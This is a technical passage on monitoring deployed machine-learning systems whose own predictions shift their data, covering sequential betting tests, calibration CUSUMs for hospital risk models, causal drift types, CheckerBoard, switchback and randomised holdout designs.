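The 1% limit has to hold at every check, not just on average. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful on Mondays and 0.83% on other days, for a weekly average of 1%. On a Monday, each check multiplies the stake by 1.04 on average, so $1 staked in the morning grows to an average of $52 by evening, after 100 checks. The monitor will then raise false alarms on Mondays more often than the budget allows. The staff could raise the limit to 2% for the whole week, but detecting a jump to 5% would then take about 566 checks instead of 223. It is better to use a separate limit and separate multipliers on Mondays.

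Choosing the wrong baseline causes a more serious failure. The staff might monitor requests instead of harm, because a program can sort all 5,000 requests a day without anyone reading the answers. Their baseline would then be a fixed input distribution in which 10% of requests are difficult. Suppose the agent solves some difficult problems the first time, so those customers stop writing and the share of difficult requests falls to 5%. The overall harm rate drops from 1% to 0.75%, but with a false-alarm budget of 100 days, the monitor raises an alarm after about 785 requests, in under four hours. The alarm correctly detects a change in the requests, but it is false as a warning of harm, and the agent caused it by solving customers' problems.

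The way staff choose answers to check can also break the guarantee. If they read only answers that customers complain about, perhaps 4% of the answers they check will be harmful, even though the overall rate is still 1%. The money then grows nearly as fast as it would after a real change, and the alarm comes after about 370 checks, which takes less than four days instead of at least 100 days. The agent could trigger this alarm just by mentioning the complaints form more often. Checking answers at random keeps the harm rate in the sample equal to the overall rate.

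### Three monitors for deployed systems

Published monitors for AI systems differ in what they treat as normal, so feedback affects them differently. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a monitor that tracks a model's average loss. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describe monitors that check for broader changes in the data.

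| Monitor | What counts as normal | What feedback can break |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average loss at most a set amount above its level before deployment | Independence between observations |
| Prinster and colleagues | Changes in the inputs that the monitor can model and correct for | The model of how the inputs change |
| Zhou and colleagues | One fixed distribution, known through a sample | Independence, and the match between the sample and current data |

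Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach is closest to the support team's bet. They compute an upper confidence limit for the model's average loss before deployment and a lower limit for its average loss since. The monitor gives a warning when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit stays valid however often the staff check it, so the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most a chosen δ. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't stay valid under repeated checks. In their simulation, one designed to be wrong 10% of the time was soon wrong more often than that when they recomputed it as data arrived.

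One set of experiments shows why it helps to monitor loss instead of inputs. A network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on images that had been blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags. Only the shift consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance, though to a person it looks like the least harmful of the three changes. On photographs with artificial fog, only the heaviest of three levels reliably led to a warning.

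One version of the method lets the loss vary over time and limits only its running average. That would handle the Monday problem if monitoring began on a Tuesday, because the running average would then never exceed 1%. But the longer monitoring runs, the more slowly the average responds to a change. If the rate jumped to 3% after a year at 1%, the average would take another year to exceed 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the usual remedy of starting a new test at every step. A test that starts on a Monday would again begin with a 2% rate, though, so the tolerance has to cover the worst normal period.

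They also account for uncertainty about the baseline, which the bet did not. In their simulations, a sample of 1,000 observations left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points above the measured loss. For the support agent, whose errors are rare, the margin would be smaller but would still delay detection. If the staff found 10 harmful answers in 1,000 checks before deployment, the true rate could be as high as 1.8% (at 97.5% confidence). A bet against 1.8% instead of 1% takes about 470 checks to detect a jump to 5%. With 100 harmful answers in 10,000 checks, the limit falls to 1.2% and the delay to 270 checks.

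Podkopaev and Ramdas let the distribution drift but assume independent observations, and returning customers break that assumption. Their confidence limits come from the same family of methods as the bet, so a version that conditions on the past is probably possible. Their method also needs someone to label the answers, although the labels can arrive late.

WATCH builds on conformal test martingales, which track the winnings from bets on how unusual each observation is. The monitor gives each observation a score, such as the size of a model's prediction error, and finds what fraction of the scores so far, including the new one, are at least as high as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and bets on it have no expected profit. Growing winnings are therefore evidence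 that the data have changed.

Feedback breaks exchangeability even when nothing has gone wrong. If good answers reduce the share of difficult requests, later requests differ systematically from earlier ones, so the order of the data carries information. The bets can then accumulate winnings even though the baseline harm rate still holds.

WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, handles mild changes in the inputs by weighting past observations. If the share of difficult requests falls from 10% to 5%, each past difficult request counts half as much and each routine one counts 1.06 times as much. WATCH then compares the new answer with past answers weighted to match the mix of requests that the agent now receives. A second martingale, computed from the inputs alone, determines when WATCH starts adapting and helps to explain an alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the inputs look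 normal, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

A simulation illustrates this with data that can be read as predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. WATCH adapted without raising an alarm when the patients became somewhat younger. It raised an alarm when they became much older than the patients in the training data, and also when the risk rose among children of the same ages as before, which a new microbe could cause.

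In principle, correct weights exist for any joint distribution of the data, including one where the system influences its own inputs. Computing them requires knowing that distribution and summing over every possible ordering of the data, and 30 observations already have about 2.7 × 10³² orderings. WATCH therefore assumes a simpler kind of shift. If the agent's influence doesn't fit that model, the weights are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected earlier versions of the paper, which left out a condition that is necessary even for known shifts, called bag sufficiency (a bag is the data without their order). They say the correction does not affect their experiments.

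Zhou and colleagues want to detect changes in text or images that nobody thought to specify in advance. At each step, their bettor uses past data to guess what has changed, then chooses a function that should give higher values after such a change. The bet's return is the function's value on the next observation minus its average over a calibration sample from normal operation. One version uses a language model to generate yes/no questions about the data, and another looks for patterns in numerical representations of the data.

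In a test on restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version of the method that uses a language model found the right question and detected the change sooner than the other practical methods, and only slightly later than a detector that had been given the true direction of the change. In a test on bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and the fastest method combined both versions.

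They also monitored clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system writes drafts and clinicians edit them. In notes from 60 days before and after a known model update, the adaptive monitors again detected the change sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. Zhou and colleagues mention that such data can also change because clinicians come to trust the drafts and edit them less, which would be a self-caused shift.

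The false-alarm guarantee still holds when the bettor learns, because each bet uses only past data. The calibration sample is the weak point because the proof assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution and gives the promised false-alarm rate only as the sample grows without limit. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also depends on calibration data to judge an AI agent's task step by step. If customers react to the agent, a sample from before deployment soon stops representing normal requests.

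Zhou and colleagues found that samples of only 30 worked well in their experiments, where the features were fairly common. Harmful answers from the support agent are much rarer. If 1% of answers are harmful, a sample of 30 contains no harmful answers 74% of the time. The monitor would estimate the normal rate as zero, and a bet on harmful answers could win but never lose. With γ at 10,000 and the largest stake the method allows, false alarms would come after about 1,000 checks on average, ten times as often as planned.

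## Choose a measure the system's own effects do not distort

The support agent's overall error rate can triple just because a larger share of its requests are difficult. Staff who tracked routine and difficult requests separately would find both error rates unchanged. The separate rates show whether the agent itself has got worse, though staff would still need the overall rate to know how much harm customers suffer. The problem is harder in hospitals, because a medical model can change the outcomes it predicts as well as the cases it receives.

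### When a correct warning looks wrong

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates a patient's chance of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis, assuming the patient receives only standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often, and reduced deaths and organ failure. Clinicians' use of TREWS also depended on their past experience with it, so its influence probably keeps changing.

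Suppose a similar model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of shock and rates the other 800 as low risk. Under standard care, 60% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others would go into shock. If staff treat every flagged patient and treatment lowers the risk to 15%, 30 of the 200 go into shock instead of 120. Treatment has spared 90 patients, but 85% of the warnings now look wrong, compared with 40% under standard care.

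An obvious fix is to check the model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes it has not altered. The table counts an error whenever a flagged patient avoids shock or a low-risk patient goes into it:

| Situation | Share of flagged patients that staff treat | Error rate among untreated patients | True error rate under standard care | Wrong warnings among untreated flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
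| Start | 50% | 8.9% | 12% | 40% |
| Trust falls | 20% | 10.8% | 12% | 40% |
| Trust rises | 90% | 5.9% | 12% | 40% |
| Trust rises and the warnings get worse | 90% | 6.8% | 20% | 80% |

The untreated group contains too few flagged patients, who are the hardest to predict. When trust in the model falls, more flagged patients go untreated and the group's error rate rises, which could set off a false alarm even though neither the model nor the patients have changed. Rising trust can hide a real problem. In the last row, warnings are wrong twice as often as at the start, but the error rate among untreated patients has fallen from 8.9% to 6.8%.

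Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who suddenly began to follow a model more closely. A CUSUM that tracked the overall error rate among untreated patients raised far more false alarms than planned.

### Why reweighting is fragile

A standard correction weights each untreated patient by one divided by the chance that such a patient goes untreated. If staff treat half of the flagged patients, each untreated flagged patient counts twice, and the weighted error rate equals the true rate of 12%.

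These weights depend on how much clinicians trust the system. If staff begin to treat 90% of flagged patients while the monitor still uses a weight of two, the weighted error rate drops to 6.7%. If they treat only 20%, it rises to 15%. The hospital can re-estimate the weights, but it can't easily predict how that trust will change.

Even with correct weights, the estimate can be too imprecise for monitoring. When staff treat 90% of flagged patients, each untreated one has to count ten times. For 1,000 patients, the standard error then roughly doubles, from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. If staff treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated ones to weight. The problem gets worse with a more accurate model, because clinicians have better reason to follow it.

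In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested a reweighted CUSUM using the exact probabilities of treatment, which no hospital would know. The CUSUM still had zero power to detect a deterioration when clinicians' trust in the algorithm was high.

### Monitor the outcome given the prediction

Feng and colleagues address this by monitoring how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same prediction. In the table, the share of wrong warnings among flagged patients stays at 40% however much trust changes, but doubles when the warnings really get worse. For a model that predicts a percentage, the monitor tracks the calibration curve, which gives the actual frequency of the outcome at each predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% would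 go into shock under standard care.

Untreated patients can stand in for all patients with the same prediction if either of two conditions holds.

Conditional exchangeability requires that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat gives no further information about who would go into shock under standard care. This is true if clinicians base the decision only on the prediction. If they also consider age or a blood test, the monitor can include those variables and follow a separate curve for each kind of patient. But it can't include anything nobody records, such as a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell.

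Time-constant selection bias allows for unrecorded reasons, provided that their effect stays the same. For every predicted risk q,

shock rate of all patients under standard care − shock rate of untreated patients = h(q)

where h(q) must not change over time. Suppose nurses pick out the sickest flagged patients for treatment, so the shock rate is 50% among the untreated ones, although it would be 60% among all flagged patients under standard care. If the true rate falls to 30% and the gap stays at ten points, the monitor records a fall from 50% to 20%. Both levels are wrong, but the change of 30 points is right.

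The monitor has to measure such changes in percentage points. In log odds, the scale that logistic regression uses, it would record a change of 1.39 when the true change was 1.25.

This condition can hold if clinicians first choose some patients because of an unrecorded sign, treat all of them, and then use the model only to add others, even if the number they add varies with their trust in the model. The sign must also affect risk in a stable way that the later change does not alter. Data on untreated patients can't confirm either assumption, because testing them would require the missing outcomes.

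Under either condition, controlling false alarms doesn't require every kind of patient to have some chance of standard care, but detecting a change does. For example, a monitor that receives no data on untreated patients with a predicted risk above 50% can't detect whether those predictions have become wrong.

### The score-based CUSUM, step by step

Two practical problems remain. The mix of untreated patients changes with trust, and the hospital has to estimate the baseline curve from limited data. Feng and colleagues designed a score-based CUSUM for this situation:

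1. The monitor fits a baseline calibration curve to an initial set of untreated patients, from a period when the model's performance is unlikely to have changed.
2. For each later untreated patient, it computes a score, which here means how steeply the log-likelihood of the outcome would rise if the curve began to shift. In the log-odds version, the score is the outcome (1 for shock, 0 for none) minus the baseline probability, multiplied by each variable in the curve. Leaving aside those variables, a patient with a baseline risk of 30% adds 0.7 after shock and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. The average is zero at the baseline, and 0.1 if the risk has risen to 40%.
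3. It adds up the scores from every possible change point to the present and keeps the total that is largest in size, whether positive or negative. It therefore needs no guess about how large the change will be.
4. It compares this total with a control limit, which it recalculates as patients arrive.
5. It keeps re-estimating the baseline, but scores each patient against an estimate from earlier patients only. Otherwise a patient's own outcome would affect the baseline used to judge it.

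The hospital sets the control limit by simulation. Suppose it accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 400 untreated patients, checked in batches of ten. A computer generates 2,000 histories that keep the patients' real predictions but draw their outcomes at random from the baseline curve. After each batch, the computer sets the limit so that five of the remaining histories exceed it, then discards those five. After 40 batches, 200 histories, or 10%, have exceeded the limit.

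If the untreated group shifts towards low-risk patients, whose outcomes vary less, the artificial histories also vary less and the limit adjusts, unlike a limit fixed in advance.

The 10% is the chance of a false alarm during a monitoring period of fixed length, whereas the false-alarm budget γ is the average time until a false alarm. If false alarms continued at the same rate, a 10% chance over 400 patients would correspond to a γ of about 3,800 patients.

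The simulated limits can make the false-alarm rate match its target exactly if the baseline is known, but if the baseline is estimated, the rate is only guaranteed to approach the target as the initial sample grows. In simulations with a target of 0.1, the rate was too high after small initial samples but approached 0.1 as the samples grew, even though clinicians changed their treatment decisions halfway through.

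### Retraining competes with monitoring

Feng and colleagues warn in the 2022 preprint that hospitals that retrain a model while monitoring it need separate data for each task. Suppose a run of shock cases enters the training data and the new model raises all its predictions slightly. A patient who now receives a prediction of 30% might have received 28% before, and so is a little healthier than earlier patients with a prediction of 30%. Outcomes at the same prediction then depend on earlier outcomes, but the control limits assume they are independent. Randomly assigning each new patient's data to either retraining or monitoring prevents this, but leaves fewer observations for monitoring.

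The 2024 proof instead handles the dependence by conditioning on the entire past, including the current model. The test then checks the calibration of each retrained model, so the guarantee covers a sequence of models only while their calibration curves stay the same.

The preprint tested two kinds of continually retrained model on patients whose risks did not change. One was ridge regression, which here means logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The other was boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The target alarm rate was again 0.1:

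| Retrained model | Alarm rate when measuring percentage points of risk | Alarm rate when measuring log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | about 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Some of the extra alarms are correct. Even after a standard recalibration, the boosted trees did not stay perfectly calibrated, and the ridge models had small deviations that were visible only in log odds. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring deviations in percentage points, which also mean more to clinicians. In the 2024 version, no alarm rate exceeded 0.20.

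In another simulation, the researchers changed the patients' risks so that the model's predictions became wrong. After a large change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a smaller one, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs with retraining, because the model often recovered before the monitor had enough evidence. In the 2024 version, Feng and colleagues report no significant delay after a large change, so the 80-observation delay depends on the set-up. Retraining still kept many small changes from causing an alarm.

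A missing alarm can therefore mean that the model has already recovered. Patients seen between the failure and the recovery still received wrong predictions, and nobody will have investigated why. A hospital that retrains its model should record how much each update changes the predictions, as well as whether the alarm went off.

### Trust and detection delay

The same preprint simulated three levels of clinician trust in the model. At the highest, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This greatly increased the detection delay if the model had deteriorated mainly for the highest-risk patients. If it had deteriorated equally for the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients, trust made little difference to the delay, because the low-risk patients stayed untreated and their outcomes still revealed the deterioration.

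The flagged patients in the earlier table allow a rough estimate of how much treatment delays detection. When the share of wrong warnings doubles from 40% to 80%, each untreated flagged patient provides 0.33 units of evidence on average (the KL divergence). An ordinary CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 therefore needs about 21 such patients to detect the change. Collecting them takes about 210 admissions if staff treat half of the flagged patients, and more than 1,000 if staff treat 90%.

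Changes in how clinicians use unrecorded information can also hide a deterioration. In a simulation, clinicians began to give more weight to an unrecorded risk factor, which broke the assumption of constant selection bias and made the deterioration look smaller. Power fell by 30% when this change coincided with the deterioration, and by less when it came later.

Feng and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But a single event, such as the introduction of a new records system, might corrupt some of the model's inputs and disrupt clinicians' routines on the same day.

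### Postoperative nausea during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. After an initial sample of 200 patients, monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm.

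For a model that stayed fixed, the chart began to rise in May 2020 and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and infection may have affected patients' general health. The monitor couldn't distinguish between these explanations. The change in drug policy might also have changed which patients went untreated, so the alarm could be partly due to a violation of the researchers' assumption of conditional exchangeability.

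The study then retrained the model after every ten observations, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The monitor detected no change in calibration. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, rose from 0.59 to 0.63 in the preprint and from 0.54 to 0.59 in the published version. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, so a model with stable calibration could still be of little use for deciding whom to treat.

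Two limitations weaken this second result. Splitting the data meant that the initial sample of 200 took from July 2019 until October 2020 to accumulate, so the baseline included months of the pandemic. The study also used old records, so clinicians never saw the predictions. It therefore tested the method on selective treatment, but not on treatment that responds to the model.

### When to randomise

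Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, compare six designs for a nausea model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without treatment. There are three possible measures, and for each the hospital can use routine records or randomise the treatment:

| Measure | Assumptions with routine records | Assumptions with randomised treatment |
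|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions | Conditional exchangeability, and some chance of each treatment for every kind of patient | Some chance of each treatment for every kind of patient |
| Share of correct predictions in each subgroup | The same | The same |
| Overconfidence in any subgroup | Conditional exchangeability | None |

The first two measures use treatment weights, so with routine records the hospital needs a preliminary phase to learn how clinicians treat patients once they have the model. The overconfidence measure checks whether predicted risks are more extreme than actual ones by more than a set tolerance. It needs no weights, but it is harder to explain to clinicians and can trigger an alarm over a small subgroup that was badly calibrated from the start.

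In simulations where risks changed for 40% of patients, the overconfidence measure detected the change fastest. However, the researchers had given it the correct subgroups, which a hospital might not know. Randomising sped up detection when the risk changed for treated patients, but slowed it when the risk changed for untreated ones, because routine practice already left more patients untreated. Feng and colleagues prefer the overconfidence measure. They would use it with randomisation if the hospital most wants to limit the worst-case delay, and with routine records if the hospital thinks the worst case is unlikely.

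Routine records have their own biases. For example, staff may be more likely to write down nausea in a patient the model has flagged. The prediction then makes the model appear more accurate, and conditioning on the prediction doesn't correct this. The study's randomised design avoids this bias by having an expert panel judge each outcome.

A hospital might accept randomised treatment for nausea, which is unpleasant but not life-threatening. It could not defend randomly deciding whether a patient at high risk of septic shock gets antibiotics. A milder option, which the 2022 preprint mentions for cases where it is ethical, is to withhold the model's advice for randomly chosen patients and let clinicians use their own judgement. This removes the model's influence, but some selection bias remains because the clinicians' judgement still affects who goes untreated.

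Withholding the model's advice can seriously harm patients. Suppose clinicians treat 90% of flagged patients when they have the advice and would treat 30% of the same patients without it. Withholding advice from a fifth of all patients raises the number of untreated flagged patients from 20 to 44 per 1,000 admissions, which more than doubles the evidence about them. But 24 fewer patients are treated, and at the risks assumed earlier, about 11 more go into shock.

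Fybish and Susnjak likewise warn of serious ethical problems with such groups in medicine. Withholding advice is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether a model helps, or when the harm at stake is minor. If a model is introduced gradually, departments that don't yet have it can serve as a comparison, and nobody loses advice they already receive. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses randomised experiments to establish whether predictions change outcomes at all.

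Suppose the support agent flags draft answers that may be harmful, and staff rewrite them before sending. Customers never receive the flagged drafts, so a count of harmed customers would make correct flags look wrong. Unlike a hospital, the company can measure how often the flags were right by keeping the original drafts and asking staff to grade a random sample. Grading can't show how a customer would have responded to a bad answer, so the company may still miss harms that depend on that response.

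## Test whether the system caused the shift

Suppose the support agent's difficult requests rise from 500 a day to 2,500, while routine ones stay at 4,500. This alone raises the harmful error rate from 1% to 2.3%. A faulty product update could have caused the rise. So could the agent, if its answers no longer solve customers' problems and they write again the next day. Once the numbers settle, the two cases might look like this:

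| | Faulty product update | Unhelpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| New difficult problems a day | 2,000 | 400 |
| Share of difficult requests that lead to another one the next day | 20% | 84% |
| Difficult requests a day | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Difficult requests a day if human staff solve every problem at first contact | 2,000 | 400 |

A detector that receives only the daily counts gets the same data in both cases, so no threshold can distinguish them. The company needs to know which case it is in because putting human staff at first contact would remove 84% of the difficult requests if the agent is the cause, but only 20% if the update is.

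Retraining also works differently when the system caused the shift, because the retrained model changes its data again. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) simulates credit applicants whose data respond to the model that scores them. Over ten rounds, the accuracy of a model that nobody updated fell from 72% to 63%, while a model retrained every round stayed at 72%. However, retraining pushed the data further from their starting point and in less predictable directions. The retrained model stayed accurate only because it received correct labels for every round, which few companies have.

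Most real shifts are caused partly by the system and partly by outside changes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory of performative prediction to this case. A share α of the data comes from an outside source that changes over time, and the rest comes from a source that responds to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback. If each round of retraining would otherwise multiply a model's distance from the stable point by 1.2, retraining might never settle. With α at 30%, the factor falls to 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 and the distance shrinks. But the stable point now moves with the outside source, so retraining keeps up only if that source changes slowly.

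### What observation can identify

Barboza and colleagues treat a data stream as the product of a network of causes and effects, and classify drift by the part of the network that changes. They simulated each type and measured whether the inputs changed and whether the relation between inputs and outcome appeared to change. The examples here apply their types to the support agent:

| Type of drift | Example | Inputs changed | Relation to outcome appeared to change |
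|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous: a starting variable changes | More customers own an old device | Yes | Yes |
| Endogenous: an intermediate variable responds differently to its causes | The same fault now leads to more requests | Yes | Yes |
| Confounder: a variable that affects both an input and the outcome changes | Customers have less technical skill, which affects both their wording and their success with instructions | Yes | Yes |
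| Target: the outcome responds differently to its causes | The agent makes more errors on the same requests | No | Yes |
| Structural: a causal link appears or disappears | A new law makes the customer's country matter | Varied | Varied |

Only target drift changed the relation between the inputs and the outcome while leaving the inputs unchanged. If the support team finds that pattern, it should examine the agent's answers before it looks for a change in the customers. The other patterns overlap. Exogenous drift seemed to change the relation to the outcome when the true relation had not changed, probably because the researchers estimated it with a simple regression that fits some ranges of the inputs better than others.

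If a confounder is unrecorded, observational data can't show whether the causal effect has changed or only the correlation. For example, a drug can seem to have stopped working if sicker patients are more likely to get it and the patient population becomes sicker. When several types of drift occurred together, the combined pattern was mostly the sum of their separate patterns, but Barboza and colleagues say separating the causes is still hard.

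Even a correct classification wouldn't show whether the agent caused the shift. It only identifies which part of the network changed, and an agent that drives away routine customers changes the same part as a holiday does. The term "endogenous" can mislead here, because Fybish and Susnjak use it for shifts that a deployed model causes, whereas Barboza and colleagues use it for a change in any intermediate variable, whatever the cause. To find out whether the agent is the cause, the company has to vary what the agent does and check whether the data change in response.

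### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard detection for this purpose. It replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that has nothing to do with the right answer:

1. It splits the cases into groups by one feature, such as income above or below the average. It predicts 1 for one group and 0 for the other.
2. After τ cases, which make up one trial, it swaps the two predictions. It keeps swapping them every τ cases.
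3. In each trial, it compares the first w cases with the last w. For each class, it records how the density of correctly predicted cases has changed, and does the same for incorrectly predicted ones.
4. After the last trial, it applies a rank test (the Mann-Whitney U test) to the two sets of changes. The test puts all the changes in order of size and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

Swapping the favoured group between trials separates the system's effect from an outside trend. Suppose a lender approves only high earners in one trial and only low earners in the next, and each approval encourages similar people to apply. High earners' share of applications might rise by 5 points in the first trial and fall by 5 in the second. If rising wages also add 3 points per trial, the changes are +8 and −2. With rising wages alone, they would be +3 and +3. An outside trend continues whichever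 group the lender approves, so subtracting one change from the other removes it.

The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions per setting, a significance level of 0.01, τ at 1,000 and w at 100. The cases came from many small clusters, and a prediction could make its cluster more or less likely to produce later cases. The feedback strength σ is the size of that change, on a scale where clusters start with random weights between 0 and 1. These are the detection rates in two of the settings:

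| Feedback strength σ | Correct predictions make similar cases rarer | Correct predictions make similar cases more common, in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

At the weakest feedback strength, the test's detection rate was no higher than its false detection rate. Longer trials raised the detection rate at every strength because the feedback had more time to build up.

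Across all the experiments, the false detection rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but a significance level of 0.01 should give a rate of about 1%, or 2% if a detection in either of the two classes counts. One possible reason for the higher rates is that the rank test assumes independent observations, while consecutive trials draw on the same slowly changing population.

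For comparison, they ran two ordinary drift detectors alongside a simple threshold model. ADWIN, which monitored the inputs, detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than CheckerBoard, but it would also respond to a shift the system didn't cause. DDM, which monitored the error rate, detected nothing because the feedback didn't make the model less accurate. A self-caused shift can even improve a model's score, and a monitor based on rising error will miss it.

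CheckerBoard loses power quickly as a normal threshold model handles more of the traffic. The detection rate was 100% when that model handled none of the cases, 58% when it handled a quarter and 4% when it handled half. The threshold model soon drew in the cases it predicted correctly, and the stream then settled, leaving little change to detect. A team that wants to use CheckerBoard should therefore do so before or soon after deployment. An agent that has been running for a year may have finished reshaping its requests, and the test would then detect no drift even though the agent caused the current mix.

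CheckerBoard also struggles when outcomes are rare. In tests that added artificial feedback to real datasets, it worked almost perfectly on loan and water-quality data, but never detected feedback in both classes of a credit-card dataset where 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 cases contains any fraud. Harmful answers occur at a rate of 1%, or about one per window, so the support team would do better to track something more common, such as the share of difficult requests.

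CheckerBoard also tests only once, at the end, so it can't serve as a running alarm. At 5,000 requests a day, collecting 100,000 cases takes 20 days. If the team repeated the test every 20 days with a false detection rate of 10%, it would get a false detection every 200 days on average, instead of every 2,000 days at the intended 1%.

### Choosing when to swap

CheckerBoard resembles a switchback experiment, which alternates a whole system between two treatments over time. Swaps at fixed intervals can coincide with regular patterns in people's behavior. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that switches every hour, so that 8–9am gets the same treatment every day and the morning rush looks like a treatment effect. With τ at 2,500, the support team would have the same problem, because one pattern would cover every morning and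 the other every afternoon. Hu proposes drawing the length of each period at random. One such design reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32% in long experiments, compared with tossing a coin for each block of fixed length.

A switchback can provide little evidence even when it covers many requests. In an example from *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026), a platform sets one fare for each block of 1,000 requests, so its 20,000 requests contain only 20 independent assignments. The paper's test compares the observed difference between treatments with the differences that other random assignments would have produced. It leaves out the start of each period, when the previous treatment may still have an effect, and needs no model of how the data behave over time. CheckerBoard's fixed pattern doesn't allow such a test, but the team could choose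 the pattern for each trial by tossing a coin.

### Randomise the prediction

CheckerBoard tests whether predictions change which cases arrive next. OPAB, a July 2026 method from *Actions Have Consequences*, tests whether a prediction changes the outcome of its own case. It randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then compares the two groups' outcomes with a chi-squared test. Comparing cases by the model's own predictions wouldn't work, because the model is meant to separate cases that would have ended differently anyway.

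The paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, and 3.84 is the critical value for a significance level of 0.05. For example, the support agent might label each request "simple" and send a standard answer, or "difficult" and investigate further. If 30% of customers write again after the first label and 20% after the second, N is 144. That number makes the average test statistic equal to the critical value, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the team needs about twice as many, or 294 per group. If the rates are 21% and 20%, it needs about 25,600 per group. The paper calls effects that are too small for the available sample "regions of indistinguishability".

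OPAB assumes that a prediction has a similar effect on every case. If the label "simple" makes beginners write again more often and experts less often, the effects may cancel out, so a negative result wouldn't show that labels have no effect. A positive result would still show that they matter. OPAB also assumes that outcomes arrive without delay and are labeled correctly. It can run before any model is deployed, but it can't show when a shift began.

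The one test on real data used a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random. It treated an item's left or right position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. OPAB found an effect for men (p = 0.014) but not for women (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that OPAB detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The paper then measures false detections on the women's data, assuming it contains no effect, which the high p-value alone doesn't justify. An item's position on a page is also quite different from a prediction about a customer.

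### Hold out some customers

A randomised holdout is simpler. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which distorts the outcomes just as treatment for septic shock does. The hospital would calculate no score for a random group of women, and doctors would decide their treatment as they did before the score existed.

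Women in the holdout lose the benefit of the score, but a holdout that is too small produces an inaccurate update for everyone else. Under certain assumptions, the total harm from both can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients would mean only four times the harm. A method that leaves the score slightly biased harms every patient somewhat, so the total harm grows in proportion to N.

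A holdout designed for updating a model can also show what caused a shift. Suppose the company assigns a random 5% of customers to human staff, who solve problems as well as they always have. If the product update caused the rise in difficult requests, their share rises from 10% to 36% in both groups. If the agent caused it, the share rises to 36% among the agent's customers and stays near 10% in the holdout. With 250 requests a day from held-out customers, staff could distinguish the two causes within a day or two of the shift. The company has to assign customers rather than single requests because the agent's effect appears when the same customer writes again.

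| Test | What it varies | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| CheckerBoard | The prediction for each group of cases, swapped over time | Whether predictions change which cases arrive |
| OPAB | The prediction for each case, at random | Whether predictions change outcomes |
| Holdout | Whether a customer gets the agent at all | How much of a shift is due to the agent |

For a deployed agent, the holdout is usually the best choice. It can run permanently, it measures the agent's actual behaviour, and it still works after the data have settled. However, it shows only the agent's total effect, not which answers are responsible.

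### What the tests cost

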